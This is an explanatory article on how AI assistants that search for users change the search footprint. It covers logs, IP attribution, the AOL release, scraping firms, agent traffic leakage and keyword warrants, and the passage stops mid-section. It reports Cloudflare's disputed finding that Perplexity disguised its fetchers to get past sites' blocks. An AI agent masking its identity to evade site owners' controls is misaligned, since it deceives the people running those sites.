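# AI agents that search for their users, and the loss of the user's own search footprint

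## What a person's own search leaves behind

When a person searches the web, the browser stores a history, the internet provider can record which services the device contacted, and the search engine and the websites log each request they receive. The records that someone could link to the person make up their *search footprint*. Police use these records to find suspects, and search companies use them to improve their results and sell advertising.

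AI assistants change this because they can do the searching themselves. When someone asks OpenAI's ChatGPT a question, the software works out what to look up, sends the queries and reads the pages. Those requests often come from OpenAI's computers, so the search engine's log shows an OpenAI address instead of the user's. The company that runs an assistant, its *provider*, has its own records. A detective investigating a crime, or someone hoping to notice a dangerous search beforehand, might use those records in place of the lost footprint. Whether they are an adequate substitute depends partly on how good the footprint was.

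### From keyboard to web page

Suppose a woman at home types "is oleander poisonous to dogs" into a search engine on her laptop and opens one of the results.

The laptop probably holds the fullest record. Its browser history lists the query, the page she opened and the time of each, unless she clears it or uses a private window. An investigator generally needs the laptop to read this history, or access to an account where the browser saves a copy.

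Her request reaches the search engine through her network operator, which is her broadband or mobile company. The operator gives her connection an *IP address*, a number that other computers use to send replies to it. These numbers usually come in geographic blocks, so an address often reveals a rough location. According to Google's *Key terms*, an operator may assign a customer a different address at each connection. Identifying a customer therefore requires both the address and the time it was used, along with the operator's own records to match them to a name and street.

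The operator cannot normally read the query, because search engines and most websites use an *encrypted connection*, in which the browser and the site scramble what they send with keys that only those two hold. The usual protocol for this is TLS (Transport Layer Security). In ordinary TLS, the browser's first message names the site it wants, and that name is not scrambled. A factsheet on the UK government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* describes the records an operator can hold as a result. They may show that a device reached a search engine, but not the search terms, or that it reached a news site, but not the articles.

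A March 2026 standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, closes part of this gap. The browser encrypts its real greeting and puts it inside a harmless outer one, so an observer can see which hosting company the browser contacted but not which of that company's sites it wanted. The name can still escape through an unencrypted lookup of the site's address, or through the address itself if only one site uses it. The standard therefore does little to hide visits to a large search engine that runs on its own addresses. Operators are also not especially restrained about what they can still see. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, ordered six companies with about 98 percent of the American mobile internet market to explain their practices, and its staff found that many operators collect far more data than customers expect, including real-time location.

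The search engine sits at the other end of the encryption and reads everything. Google publishes a specimen of the entry its servers write when someone searches for "cars". In the same layout, with invented values, the oleander search would come out roughly like this:

```
203.0.113.57 - 14/May/2026 21:14:08 - /search?q=is+oleander+poisonous+to+dogs - Chrome 148; OS X 10.15.7 - 740674ce2123e969
```

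The record of a search begins with the IP address, the *timestamp* (the date and time of the request), and the request itself, which contains the query. The browser and operating system come next, taken from the *user-agent string*, a line of identifying text that the browser sends. The last item is the number of a *cookie*, a small file that a site places in the browser and that the browser sends back on every later visit. The cookie links a person's separate searches because it stays until it expires or the person deletes it, while their IP address may change overnight.

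That line doesn't include a name. But if she has signed in to a Google Account, Google can also file the search under the account, which typically has a name and an email address.

Then she clicks on a result, and a site about garden plants writes its own entry. Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a common web server program, gives a widely used layout for these. Slightly shortened, hers would be:

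```
203.0.113.57 - - [14/May/2026:21:14:31 +0000] "GET /plants/oleander HTTP/1.1" 200 18204 "google.com" "Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) ... Chrome/148.0.0.0"
```

The two hyphens are empty fields, and the second would hold a login name if the page had required a password. The 200 means the request succeeded, and 18204 is the size of the page. The next field is the *referrer*, the page the browser came from. Most browsers now trim this to the name of the previous site, so the plant site's log shows that she came from Google but not what she typed there.

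Two of these fields are less reliable than people tend to assume. The user-agent string is only the browser's description of itself, and other software can send the same string. According to Apache's manual, the address may not belong to the machine the user is sitting at. If the request passes through a proxy (a relay server), the log records the proxy's address instead.

### Software, company, account, person

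*Attribution* means connecting a recorded request to whoever or whatever is responsible for it. It has four levels, and success at one does not ensure success at the next.

Both log lines point to Chrome on a Mac as the software. Anyone can look up the address in public registries to find the company, which is the broadband firm that holds that block of addresses. More narrowly, the account could be the broadband contract behind the address or, if she has signed in, her Google Account. If she hasn't, the cookie number serves as a kind of nameless account. Neither line records which person was typing. The laptop might be her husband's, and the contract might be in a flatmate's name.

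Police may need ordinary detective work to connect an account to a person. The Independent's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches* recounts a Pennsylvania rape case in which Google, under a keyword warrant (a court order to disclose who searched for given words), gave police an IP address. Someone using it had looked up the victim's street address twice in the hours before the attack. The IP address led police to the home of John Edward Kurtz, a prison guard. They still had to watch him and match the DNA on a cigarette butt he threw away before they could identify him as the attacker.

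### The AOL release of 2006

A search log can also be enough to identify a person without an IP address. In the summer of 2006 AOL, then a major American internet company, posted its users' searches from March to May on its research site. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) puts the release at 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, or about 32 per account. AOL had replaced each user name with a number. The company later apologised and said that a team hoping to help academic researchers had released the data without authorisation.

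Within days, two reporters traced one user's searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes some of her hundreds of searches, including one for landscapers in Lilburn, one for homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several for people with the surname Arnold. When a reporter read part of the list to her, she confirmed that the searches were hers.

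None of these queries identifies Arnold by itself. Many people might want a landscaper in Lilburn, and people look up Arnolds for many reasons. But the town, the subdivision and the surname together leave few candidates, and only the number AOL had assigned to protect her linked those searches. Without these numbers, her searches would be scattered among 21 million others in the file. A code that stands for one user without naming them is called a *pseudonymous user identifier*. The cookie number in a search engine's log is another example.

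Some entries did not even need linking. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that there were Social Security numbers among the queries.

The AOL episode shows that a long series of queries can be enough to identify someone, but not how often identification would succeed. Barbaro and Zeller traced one user, whose account had far more searches than average. AOL's spokesman knew of no other identifications at that point, although several bloggers claimed to have made some. The episode is much weaker evidence about someone with five searches, none of them local. Each AOL number also stood for an account, and the World Privacy Forum noted that more than one person may have used it.

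Arnold's case also shows that a person's searches can be badly misleading even when the person is correctly identified. She had searched for "hand tremors", "bipolar" and the effects of nicotine on the body, and a stranger reading the list would have thought she was ill. She told the reporters that she looked up medical conditions for her friends. The same files contained queries about suicide and child abuse images, and Barbaro and Zeller were already asking what the authorities can and should do with such information. There is no obvious reason those queries would be easier to interpret than Arnold's.

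### How thin the footprint could already be

Most footprints are patchier than Arnold's, and were so before anyone had an AI assistant.

IP addresses are the weakest part of a search log. A home router puts every device in the house behind one public address, so the log does not separate the parent from the teenager. Many operators, especially mobile ones, also put large groups of unrelated customers behind a single address. They do this because the older and still common kind of IP address allows for only 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that allocate them had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. *One IP address, many users*, an analysis by Giotsas and Fayed from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that hundreds or even thousands of people share one address in some cases. The customers did not choose this and mostly do not know about it. Sharing is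 heaviest where addresses are scarcest relative to users, as in much of Africa and South Asia, so an IP address from a search log is generally a better lead in Ohio than in Lagos. Telling apart the customers behind a shared address requires further records from the operator.

Other people hide their IP address on purpose with a VPN (virtual private network), which relays their traffic through its own servers. The search engine then logs the VPN's address instead of theirs. A VPN does not affect cookies or logins, so Google can still link a search to a person who is signed in to a Google Account.

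When a person searches while logged out, the record leaves out the account but keeps the IP address and cookie. If the person deletes the cookie too, Google assigns a new cookie number at the next visit, which splits the record in two. To join the two parts, someone would have to match them by IP address, by browser type, or by what the queries say, which is how the reporters identified Arnold.

Google (2008) announced that it would anonymise the IP addresses in its server logs after nine months, down from 18. Google's current policy keeps the nine-month step for advertising data in those logs, removing part of the address then and the cookie information after 18 months. In the nine months between, the cookie can still link entries that no longer have a complete address. Removing part of an address also gives fairly weak protection. Toubiana and Nissenbaum (2011), in *An Analysis of Google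 Logs Retention Policies*, examined the practice of deleting the last of the address's four numbers, which groups queries from up to 256 neighbouring addresses. They noted that these groups still contain identifying information and that part of the logs remains open to re-identification.

Users can also delete searches from their Google Accounts. Google says that full removal generally takes about two months and that copies can remain in encrypted backups for up to six months. It keeps some information longer for security reasons or to meet legal demands, and it may keep queries it has disconnected from any account.

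The closest precedent for the AI assistant is the private search engine. DuckDuckGo takes most of its ordinary links from Microsoft's Bing. It sends each request through its own servers, so Bing receives the request from DuckDuckGo, without the user's IP address or any other unique identifier. Startpage has a similar arrangement with Google and states that it does not share any part of a user's IP address. Bing and Google have therefore been answering queries for years from people they cannot identify.

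A DuckDuckGo search leaves little at the search engine either. DuckDuckGo says in its June 2026 *Privacy Policy* that it does not save IP addresses alongside searches and so has no search histories to hand over in response to legal requests. If this is accurate, an investigator is left with the device, the network operator, which can see the connection but not the query, and any sites the person went on to open. Those sites still receive the person's IP address, unless a VPN hides it, because the browser fetches their pages directly. People choose DuckDuckGo because they want this privacy, whereas a ChatGPT user may get a similar effect at the search engine without having thought about it.

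### The same search through an assistant

Now let the woman put her question to ChatGPT, and suppose that the requests leave from OpenAI's servers, which is one of several routes they can take. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into queries of its own. It gives outside search companies neither the user's IP address nor any account information, though it may pass on a general location. When it opens a web page for a user, it can identify itself with a user-agent string that OpenAI publishes, containing the name ChatGPT-User. With 198.51.100.20 standing in for an OpenAI address, the search engine and the plant site would log something like this:

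```
198.51.100.20 - 14/May/2026 21:14:10 - /search?q=oleander+toxicity+dogs - (OpenAI software) - (no user cookie)

198.51.100.20 - - [14/May/2026:21:14:12 +0000] "GET /plants/oleander HTTP/1.1" 200 18204 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 ... compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0"
```

Neither line contains her address or browser any longer, and the first no longer contains her cookie or her wording. Her broadband company can still record that her connection reached OpenAI at 21:14.

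## Who sends the request when an assistant searches

The oleander example assumed that OpenAI's servers queried a search engine and then fetched a page. That is one way to carry out a *delegated search*, a search that an assistant does because a user asked it something. In other cases, the assistant sends no request, or the request leaves from the user's own laptop or even from the home of an uninvolved stranger. A log records the address a request came from, so the route largely determines where an investigator who starts from the log will end up.

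### The routes

An assistant can answer from an *index*, a searchable store of web pages that its provider collected beforehand. OpenAI runs a crawler (a program that visits websites automatically) called OAI-SearchBot for its search features. If the plant site's page is already in the index, ChatGPT can find it there when the woman asks about her dog, without querying a search engine or visiting the site that evening. The site's log records only the crawler's visit, which may have been weeks earlier.

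The provider can also send a query to an outside search company, such as Microsoft, which returns titles, web addresses and short extracts. If the provider is OpenAI, the search company receives a query from OpenAI, with nothing to show which user prompted it. The provider can instead buy a search engine's results from a *scraping firm*, which runs searches automatically and sells the results. The search engine then logs whatever IP address the scraping firm used.

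If the extract isn't enough, the assistant can open the full page. One of the provider's servers requests it, and the website logs the provider's address. The log entry looks like the one shown earlier, with ChatGPT-User where the browser's name would normally be.

For tasks that need clicking and typing, a provider can run a complete browser in its own data centre. Google gives its web-browsing agent, Project Mariner, as an example. The website still logs the provider's address. But if the user signs in to the site through the remote browser, the site can link the visit to her account, so it matters little that the site doesn't have her own address.

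Assistants that work in these ways are *cloud-side agents*, because their requests leave from the provider's side instead of the user's connection. A *device-side agent* works through the user's own browser or computer, so it opens pages with her IP address and often with her cookies and logins. The plant site's log may look much as it would if she had done the searching herself.

Finally, developers can build their own agents and pay to use a provider's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. A veterinary practice might put such an agent on its website to answer pet owners' questions. The search might run on the practice's server, on the model provider's, or through another company that sells search to developers, and this affects what the *destination* (the search engine, database or website that receives the request) logs. The model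 provider may know only the practice's account, not which pet owner typed the question.

The table sets out who can see what. It leaves out *connectors*, through which an assistant calls an outside database or service directly.

| Route | Search engine's record | Website's record | Visible to the user's network operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own index | Nothing | Only the crawler's earlier visit | A connection to the provider |
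| Query to an outside search company | A query from the provider, perhaps with a rough location | Nothing, unless the assistant opens the page | A connection to the provider |
| Query through a scraping firm | A query from an address the firm uses, possibly a household's | Nothing, unless the assistant opens the page | A connection to the provider |
| Live page fetch | Nothing from the fetch itself | The provider's address, usually with the fetcher's name | A connection to the provider |
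| Browser in the provider's cloud | The provider's address if the agent searches there, plus the user's account if she signs in | The provider's address, plus the user's account if she signs in | A connection to the provider |
| Device-side agent | The user's address, often with her cookie or account | The user's address, often with her cookie or account | Connections to the search engine and the sites, and to the provider if the model runs there |
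| Developer's own agent | The address of whichever machine runs the search | The address of whichever machine fetches the page | A connection to the developer's service, or to the sites if the agent runs on her device |

If she clicks a link in the answer, her own browser opens the page, and the site gets her address after all. The referrer field may also show that she came from an assistant. However, Belson and Rhea note in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that visits from Claude's app arrive without a referrer.

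### What the search company receives

OpenAI says ChatGPT turns a user's question into queries of its own, a step known as *query rewriting*. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to one search partner and, after reviewing the results, send "CHS-114 conference 2025" to another. The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, an experimental drug that targets CCR8.

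When an assistant searches, a search company can receive a query about something the user had not yet heard of, and the queries from one question can go to several companies. The queries can also look unlike what most people type. *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026) cites data from the monitoring company Promptwatch showing that in August 2026 ChatGPT began making heavy use of "site:", a command that restricts a search to one website.

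OpenAI doesn't share the user's IP address or account information with its search partners, but it may send them a rough location based on the IP address. A request for good restaurants nearby may therefore become a search for "top restaurants San Francisco".

Rewriting can add other personal details. If the user has memory switched on, ChatGPT can draw on facts it saved from earlier conversations. When a vegan asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco", which gives the search company a diet and a city that the user's question didn't mention. A search that combined a rare illness with a small town would describe far fewer people than this one does, though OpenAI gives no example of that kind.

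For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* has a longer list of what is left out of search requests. Queries to Bing carry no user, account, device or session identifier and no IP address. These are all OpenAI's descriptions of its own practice, and users can't easily check what its servers send.

### How often ChatGPT asks anyone else

Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the user's browser included a field naming the supplier of each search result. Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, reports that four names appeared there. He identifies Labrador as OpenAI's own index, and Bright, Oxylabs and SERP as scraping services. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had testified in Google's antitrust trial that OpenAI began building an index in 2023.

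RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, based on 1,249 answers captured that July. RESONEO and Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, both sell services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour any particular supplier. After the field disappeared, RESONEO inferred the supplier from the format of the results, so its later figures are a little less certain.

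ChatGPT searched very differently on free and paid accounts. On a free account, the median answer involved one search and 11 results, and ChatGPT never opened a page. Labrador supplied nearly all the results for questions with stable answers and about half for questions about live events. On a paid account in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers, the median was six searches and 100 results. About three quarters of those results came from Bright, which RESONEO identifies as scraped Google results.

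The question of whether oleander poisons dogs has a stable answer, so if the woman has a free account, ChatGPT would probably answer without searching, and the two ChatGPT log lines shown earlier would not exist. Her question would leave traces on her laptop and at OpenAI, and her broadband company could record the connection between them, but no search engine or plant site would have any record from that evening.

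A site can also fail to record a reader even when ChatGPT uses the full page. RESONEO built a test page that displayed a new code at each visit and saved that code in the server's log. One account asked ChatGPT for the page, and the log recorded a visit from ChatGPT-User. Twenty-two minutes later, an unconnected account in another country asked for the same page. ChatGPT gave it the first account's code from a saved copy, and the log showed no second visit.

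Such copies counted as fresh for about half an hour. After that, the next user to ask still got the old copy while ChatGPT fetched a new one in the background. An entry from ChatGPT-User is therefore decent evidence that somebody asked for the page at about that time, though it gives little indication of how many people read it. The person whose request triggered the visit may have received an older version.

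### Fetchers that give their names, and some that don't

Providers usually identify their fetchers in the user-agent string. OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User, Anthropic uses Claude-User, and the AI search company Perplexity uses Perplexity-User. Google uses Google-Agent for agents that browse from its infrastructure, and the rest of that string resembles Chrome on an Android phone or a Linux computer.

The name in a request proves little by itself, since any software can send it. But OpenAI and Google publish the IP addresses that their fetchers use, so a site can check a log entry against the list. Some operators also sign their requests cryptographically. A matching address identifies the software and the company but not the user, because requests for every ChatGPT user carry the name ChatGPT-User and come from OpenAI's addresses.

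Providers treat these fetches differently from crawling because a user triggers them. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit. OpenAI warns that those rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them. A site that wants to keep assistants out may have to block them by name or address, which gives an assistant's operator a reason to disguise its requests.

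In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was disguising some of its visits to websites. Cloudflare's engineers set up new websites with instructions for all crawlers to stay away, asked Perplexity about them, and got detailed answers. They found that some visits came from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account, and PPC Land notes that Perplexity claims on its help pages to crawl only in compliance with robots.txt. The finding concerns one company in 2025, so it doesn't show how common disguised fetching is now. A site owner who saw one of these visits in the server logs would have taken it for a person's visit. A device-side agent can give the same impression without any disguise, because the browser it uses really is Chrome.

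How much web traffic comes from fetching on a user's behalf is hard to measure cleanly. Belson and Rhea of Cloudflare found that in one week of June 2025, Anthropic's software requested about 70,900 web pages for every visit Claude sent to a website. The requests include both user-prompted fetching and crawling for other purposes, such as training, and the visits omit click-throughs from the app. MediaPost reports an estimate by the marketing software company Semrush that between 15 and 66.3 percent of ChatGPT sessions had search enabled, depending on the date. This is a share of conversations, not of web traffic.

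Even an exact count of fetches would be a poor guide to the number of delegated searches. Of the roughly 58,000 web addresses retrieved for the answers that RESONEO captured, ChatGPT opened only about 760.

### Searches that appear to come from a stranger's home

The scraping firms among ChatGPT's suppliers may cause a search engine to log an ordinary-looking household IP address that belongs to the wrong household, which is a worse problem than a missing name.

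There is good evidence that ChatGPT has used Google's results. In 2025 two researchers, working independently, each invented a word, put it on a web page that only Google's crawler could read, and asked ChatGPT about it. PPC Land reported that the paid version explained both words and the free version explained neither. RESONEO later reran ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing and looked for the addresses that Bright had supplied. A third of them were on Google's first page, compared with one in twenty on Bing. For nine in ten of the addresses on Google's page, the title matched Google's exactly.

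Rudzki describes a small test that is more troubling for anyone who relies on Google's logs. His colleague Malte Landwehr chose a website with no visitors from search and asked ChatGPT about it on certain days. The statistics Google gives the site's owner rose on those days. Google had evidently not screened out all of these automated searches, at least from those figures.

Google tries to keep scrapers out with a system called SearchGuard, which sends the visitor's browser a small program to run, and sometimes a puzzle, to separate people from automated software. In a December 2025 complaint against SerpApi, a Texas scraping firm, Google (2025) alleges that the firm gets past SearchGuard by disguising hundreds of millions of queries a day as human ones. The complaint quotes SerpApi's founder on "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses".

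Some of the addresses sold in this trade are residential. A *residential proxy* relays somebody else's traffic through a home internet connection, so the destination logs the home's address. The householder may have agreed to this in the small print of a free app, or may unknowingly have an infected device. Reddit is suing SerpApi, Oxylabs, Perplexity and a proxy seller called AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) reproduces an Oxylabs advertisement for New York proxies with residential addresses, where customers can choose the Bronx or Buffalo. It also links AWMProxy's past operation to a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, that was active until 2021.

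Suppose ChatGPT's oleander query reached Google in this way, through a house in Buffalo. The entry could look like this:

```
192.0.2.44 - 14/May/2026 21:14:10 - /search?q=oleander+toxicity+dogs - Chrome 148; Windows 10 - 5c1e90b7a2d4f368
```

Nothing in this line points to OpenAI. If a neighbourhood dog had died of oleander poisoning and police had a keyword warrant, Google's response could lead them to a family that had never searched for the plant. An address shared by hundreds of mobile customers is a weak lead, but one of those customers did the search, whereas here the person who searched isn't among the candidates.

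The court filings support parts of the chain. Oxylabs appears both in ChatGPT's supplier field and among Reddit's defendants, although RESONEO found that it supplied only news results. The evidence against Perplexity is more direct. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer, and when Reddit published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, Perplexity was reproducing its contents within hours.

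The link to ChatGPT's main scraping supplier is weaker. Rudzki thinks "Bright" is very likely Bright Data, a large seller of web data, but that company is not a defendant in either case. The label "SERP" is a common abbreviation for a search results page, so it does not establish that SerpApi was involved. Neither complaint traces an assistant's query through a particular home internet connection. Given what these firms advertise, some delegated searches probably reach Google through household connections, but the filings do not show how many.

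Google may also be able to recognise much of this traffic. In response to a subpoena from Reddit, it counted about 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit material that SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy had obtained in the first 13 days of July 2025. SerpApi accounted for 1.84 billion of them. If Google can attribute pages to scraping firms on that scale, it could in principle flag the same entries before giving them to police. The complaint does not explain how Google matched the pages to the firms, or how many disguised searches it missed.

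The courts have not yet tested these facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a New York judge let most of Reddit's copyright-related claims go ahead, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true. In California, a judge dismissed Google's complaint in July 2026. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that she dismissed an amended version in November and gave Google until November 30 to try again. Her objections concerned copyright and licensing. She accepted that rotating addresses and faking browser details to get past SearchGuard would count as circumvention, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026). SerpApi advertises this disguise to its customers.

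### Agents on the user's own computer

A device-side agent can leave the user with a larger footprint than she would have had by searching for herself. People sometimes run an agent at home to keep their questions away from a provider, but even if the model runs entirely on the user's laptop, the agent still has to visit websites over her connection.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that research a question and write up the answer. The agents contacted 70 to 140 *domains* (site names such as example.com) per question. A person looking into oleander herself might open a handful of pages. If she used one of these agents, dozens of veterinary, gardening and poison-control sites could each log her home IP address, and her network operator could see the whole list of sites.

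The researchers studied what an observer on the network, such as a broadband company or an employer, could work out from that list. They assumed the observer could see the domains, the order and timing of the visits, and the amount of data, but no queries or page contents. To imitate such an observer, they ran known questions through an agent and recorded which domains it visited. They then gave a language model five of these questions with their lists of domains as examples, and had it guess the question behind a new list. They took the questions from three public collections used in search research and set aside 20 from each for testing.

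The main result is that the attack recovered over 73 percent of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. GPT-4 graded each guess from 0 to 1 on four kinds of similarity, so this figure is not the share of questions reconstructed. With an agent called GPT-Researcher and one of the collections, the guesses averaged 0.77 for matching the prompt's purpose and 0.735 for matching the kinds of source it needed, but only 0.52 for matching the specific things it was about. An observer of the oleander search might therefore gather that somebody in the house is worried about a poisoned pet, without learning which plant is involved.

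The attack was weaker on the agents that most resemble an assistant working in a browser. On the same questions, the score for purpose fell to 0.565 for AutoGen and 0.54 for Browser-Use. AutoGen was also the only agent whose record came from real network traffic, including the advertising and tracking that a broadband company would have to sift through. The other agents' records came from cleaner logs, so the best scores probably overstate what an observer could infer. The researchers also made sure that the questions required visits to several pages, and a quick factual lookup would reveal much less.

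Jeong and colleagues then tried to profile users over time. They invented people with 32 traits each, such as age, religion and political ideology, and had a language model write a week's worth of questions for each person. From 21 to 35 questions per person, the attack inferred up to 19 of the 32 traits with high accuracy. Real users might be harder to profile, because the researchers deliberately worked chosen traits into the questions, but a broadband company can watch a user for much longer than a week.

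The prompt attack still worked when the researchers hid 40 percent of the domains from the observer. Defences such as adding decoy searches or visiting fewer distinctive sites reduced its effectiveness by 29 percent on average, with little harm to the agent's answers. A VPN would give more protection against the broadband company, but the VPN company could then see the sites. Encrypted Client Hello would also hide some of the domain names. The researchers assumed that the user had neither.

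Many device-side agents rely on a model that runs on a provider's servers, so the provider has a record of the conversation in addition to everything the sites and the operator can log. OpenAI's Deep Research, a cloud-side research agent, browses from OpenAI's own servers, so the user's broadband company can see only that she connected to OpenAI. OpenAI, however, has the list of domains that Deep Research visited. In a small test with five questions, these domains were about as revealing as GPT-Researcher's, with a score of 0.68 for purpose.

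## What search engines can no longer tell

When the query "oleander toxicity dogs" arrives from one of OpenAI's servers, the search company still knows the subject and exact time of the search, but not who asked (*identity*), which other queries came from the same person (*linkage*), or what that person typed (*wording*). It also can't show that person a warning or a helpline number (*contact*). These losses don't always occur together. For example, an agent running on the user's device may search under the user's own address and cookie but in words the user never typed.

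### Two searches for a house in Pennsylvania

The Kurtz case also shows how much can depend on the searcher's identity. In July 2016 a man entered a house on a remote cul-de-sac outside Milton, Pennsylvania, where a woman was asleep while her husband worked an overnight shift. He took her away in a vehicle, raped her, and left her in a secluded spot 0.7 miles from her home.

The state police had no suspect. On September 14, Trooper Joel Follmer applied for a warrant to search Google's records, although he had no direct evidence that the attacker had used Google. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, Chief Justice Todd (2025) quotes Follmer's reasoning that the attacker had probably studied the woman beforehand, including online, because few people would have known where the house was and the attacker seemed to know that her husband was out. The warrant covered searches for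 her name, image or address between July 13 and July 20.

More than a year later, Google reported the two searches, made hours before the attack, that led police to John Kurtz. Police had not suspected him before then. He confessed to the rape and to attacks involving four other women over five years, and is serving a sentence of 59 to 280 years.

Google's answer also included people who had nothing to do with the crime. Donohue (2025), in her dissent in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, counts 14 IP addresses. According to an Associated Press story in The Independent, a prosecutor put the total at 57 searches, many by first responders trying to find the house just after the attack.

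The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction in December 2025, but the justices split 3-3-1 on the reasons. Justice Wecht and two colleagues held that Kurtz could not expect his searches to be private, because he had voluntarily given them to Google. They relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. Three other justices thought they didn't have to settle that question, because the police had a warrant that, in their view, rested on *probable cause*, here a fair probability that Google's records held evidence of the crime. One of the three, Mundy (2025), added that she would have agreed with Wecht about privacy if the case had required deciding it.

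Donohue, the lone dissenter, thought Google, with 85 to 90 percent of the American search market, was too dominant for using it to count as a free choice. She also found that Follmer's affidavit did not establish probable cause. Kurtz's lawyer had also complained that the affidavit relied on guesswork, but conceded that "It was a good guess."

### Five accounts in Colorado

Police in Denver made a similar guess in 2020. A house fire had killed five people there on August 5, and a neighbour's camera had recorded three masked figures with what appeared to be a gas canister. According to *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (Hood, 2023), investigators obtained at least 23 search warrants over the next two months without finding a suspect. They then asked Google who had searched for any of nine versions of the address in the 15 days before the fire.

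Google refused the first warrant, which required names and birth dates immediately, and the second, which required two days of location data for each account. It complied with a third, which required an identifying code and IP address for each device, and produced a spreadsheet of 61 searches made from eight accounts.

Five of the accounts had Colorado IP addresses, and police used another warrant to get the account holders' names. One was a relative of the victims, and further records ruled out a second person. The other three, all teenagers, faced murder charges. The National Law Review (2023) reports that one defendant had googled the address 14 times before the fire.

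The Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors use this evidence, but it gave searchers more protection than Wecht would. Hood, writing for the majority, held that the state constitution protects a person's search history even when it is linked only to an IP address. He assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no probable cause against any individual, but found that they had acted in good faith. *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that both courts relied on Google's terms of service but reached opposite conclusions about whether police needed a warrant.

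### The dispute over keyword warrants

The main objection to these warrants is that Google has to look through everyone's searches to find the few that match. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, puts the number of users searched in the Colorado case at a billion. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024), written with two associations of defence lawyers for the Kurtz appeal, compares keyword warrants to the *general warrants* of the eighteenth century. General warrants let officials search people's belongings without suspecting anyone in particular, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution was written to forbid them. EFF argues that police should need probable cause for every user whose data Google searches, which they can hardly ever show for a keyword warrant.

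Librarians had a different objection, that people who fear surveillance avoid some subjects. ACLU (2024), a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union, library groups and the Internet Archive, makes this argument and adds that a search history reveals far more than a list of borrowed books. It describes how American libraries came to delete borrowing histories by default after the September 11 attacks, when the government sought access to them.

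Prosecutors reply that a good warrant is narrow. The one in Kurtz covered a single woman's name and address for one week, and it was reasonable to think that someone who planned such an attack would have looked her up. But Brookings' *Keyword search warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2024) points out that to find the people who searched for an address, Google must also establish that far more people did not, and investigators must justify that part of the process.

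Each argument seems right about a different kind of warrant. Few people search for a particular house on a rural cul-de-sac, and police can check 14 addresses. But during a series of bombings in Austin, Texas, police asked for everyone who had searched for terms such as "pipe bomb" and "low explosives", which students, novelists and people who have just watched the news will also search for. A narrow result also doesn't resolve EFF's complaint about the search that produced it.

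The courts are still working this out. EFF (2025) repeated the general-warrant argument in Virginia. Aldrete (2026) reports in *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* that Google is fighting a keyword warrant in a homicide case. According to Paul, Weiss, the US Supreme Court held in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, but it left open whether the warrant in that case was valid.

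### What the warrant would return now

If Kurtz had asked a cloud-side agent to find the house, Google's log could contain the provider's IP address, a stranger's, or no record of the search, depending on how the search was routed. In the last case, police would get the same reply as if nobody had looked up the house.

The way Denver police narrowed their list would also become risky. They pursued the accounts with Colorado IP addresses, which made sense because a local arsonist would probably search from home. An agent's request may instead come from a data centre in another state, so the same filter could remove the arsonist's search from the list.

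Police would still have part of the lead. An entry from OpenAI a few hours before the attack would show that somebody had probably asked ChatGPT about the house, and police could take the time and the query to OpenAI, though OpenAI might not be able to find the user. A person planning a crime may also do some of the searching without an assistant. The Denver warrant covered Google Maps, and someone who needs directions to a house is likely to open a map on their own phone.

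Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this loss will matter. Google doesn't publish how many keyword warrants it receives, and the prosecutor in Kurtz thought police don't use them very often.

### Which queries came from one person

Fourteen searches for the same house are more suspicious if they come from one person than if they come from 14 different people. A search engine can distinguish these cases only if it can link the queries, usually through a cookie or an account. Medical researchers also depend on being able to link queries this way.

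Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, tested whether searches could give early warning of pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat. They identified people in Microsoft's search logs whose queries suggested a recent diagnosis. They then looked for symptoms in those people's searches from the preceding months and trained a statistical model to predict who would later search like a newly diagnosed patient.

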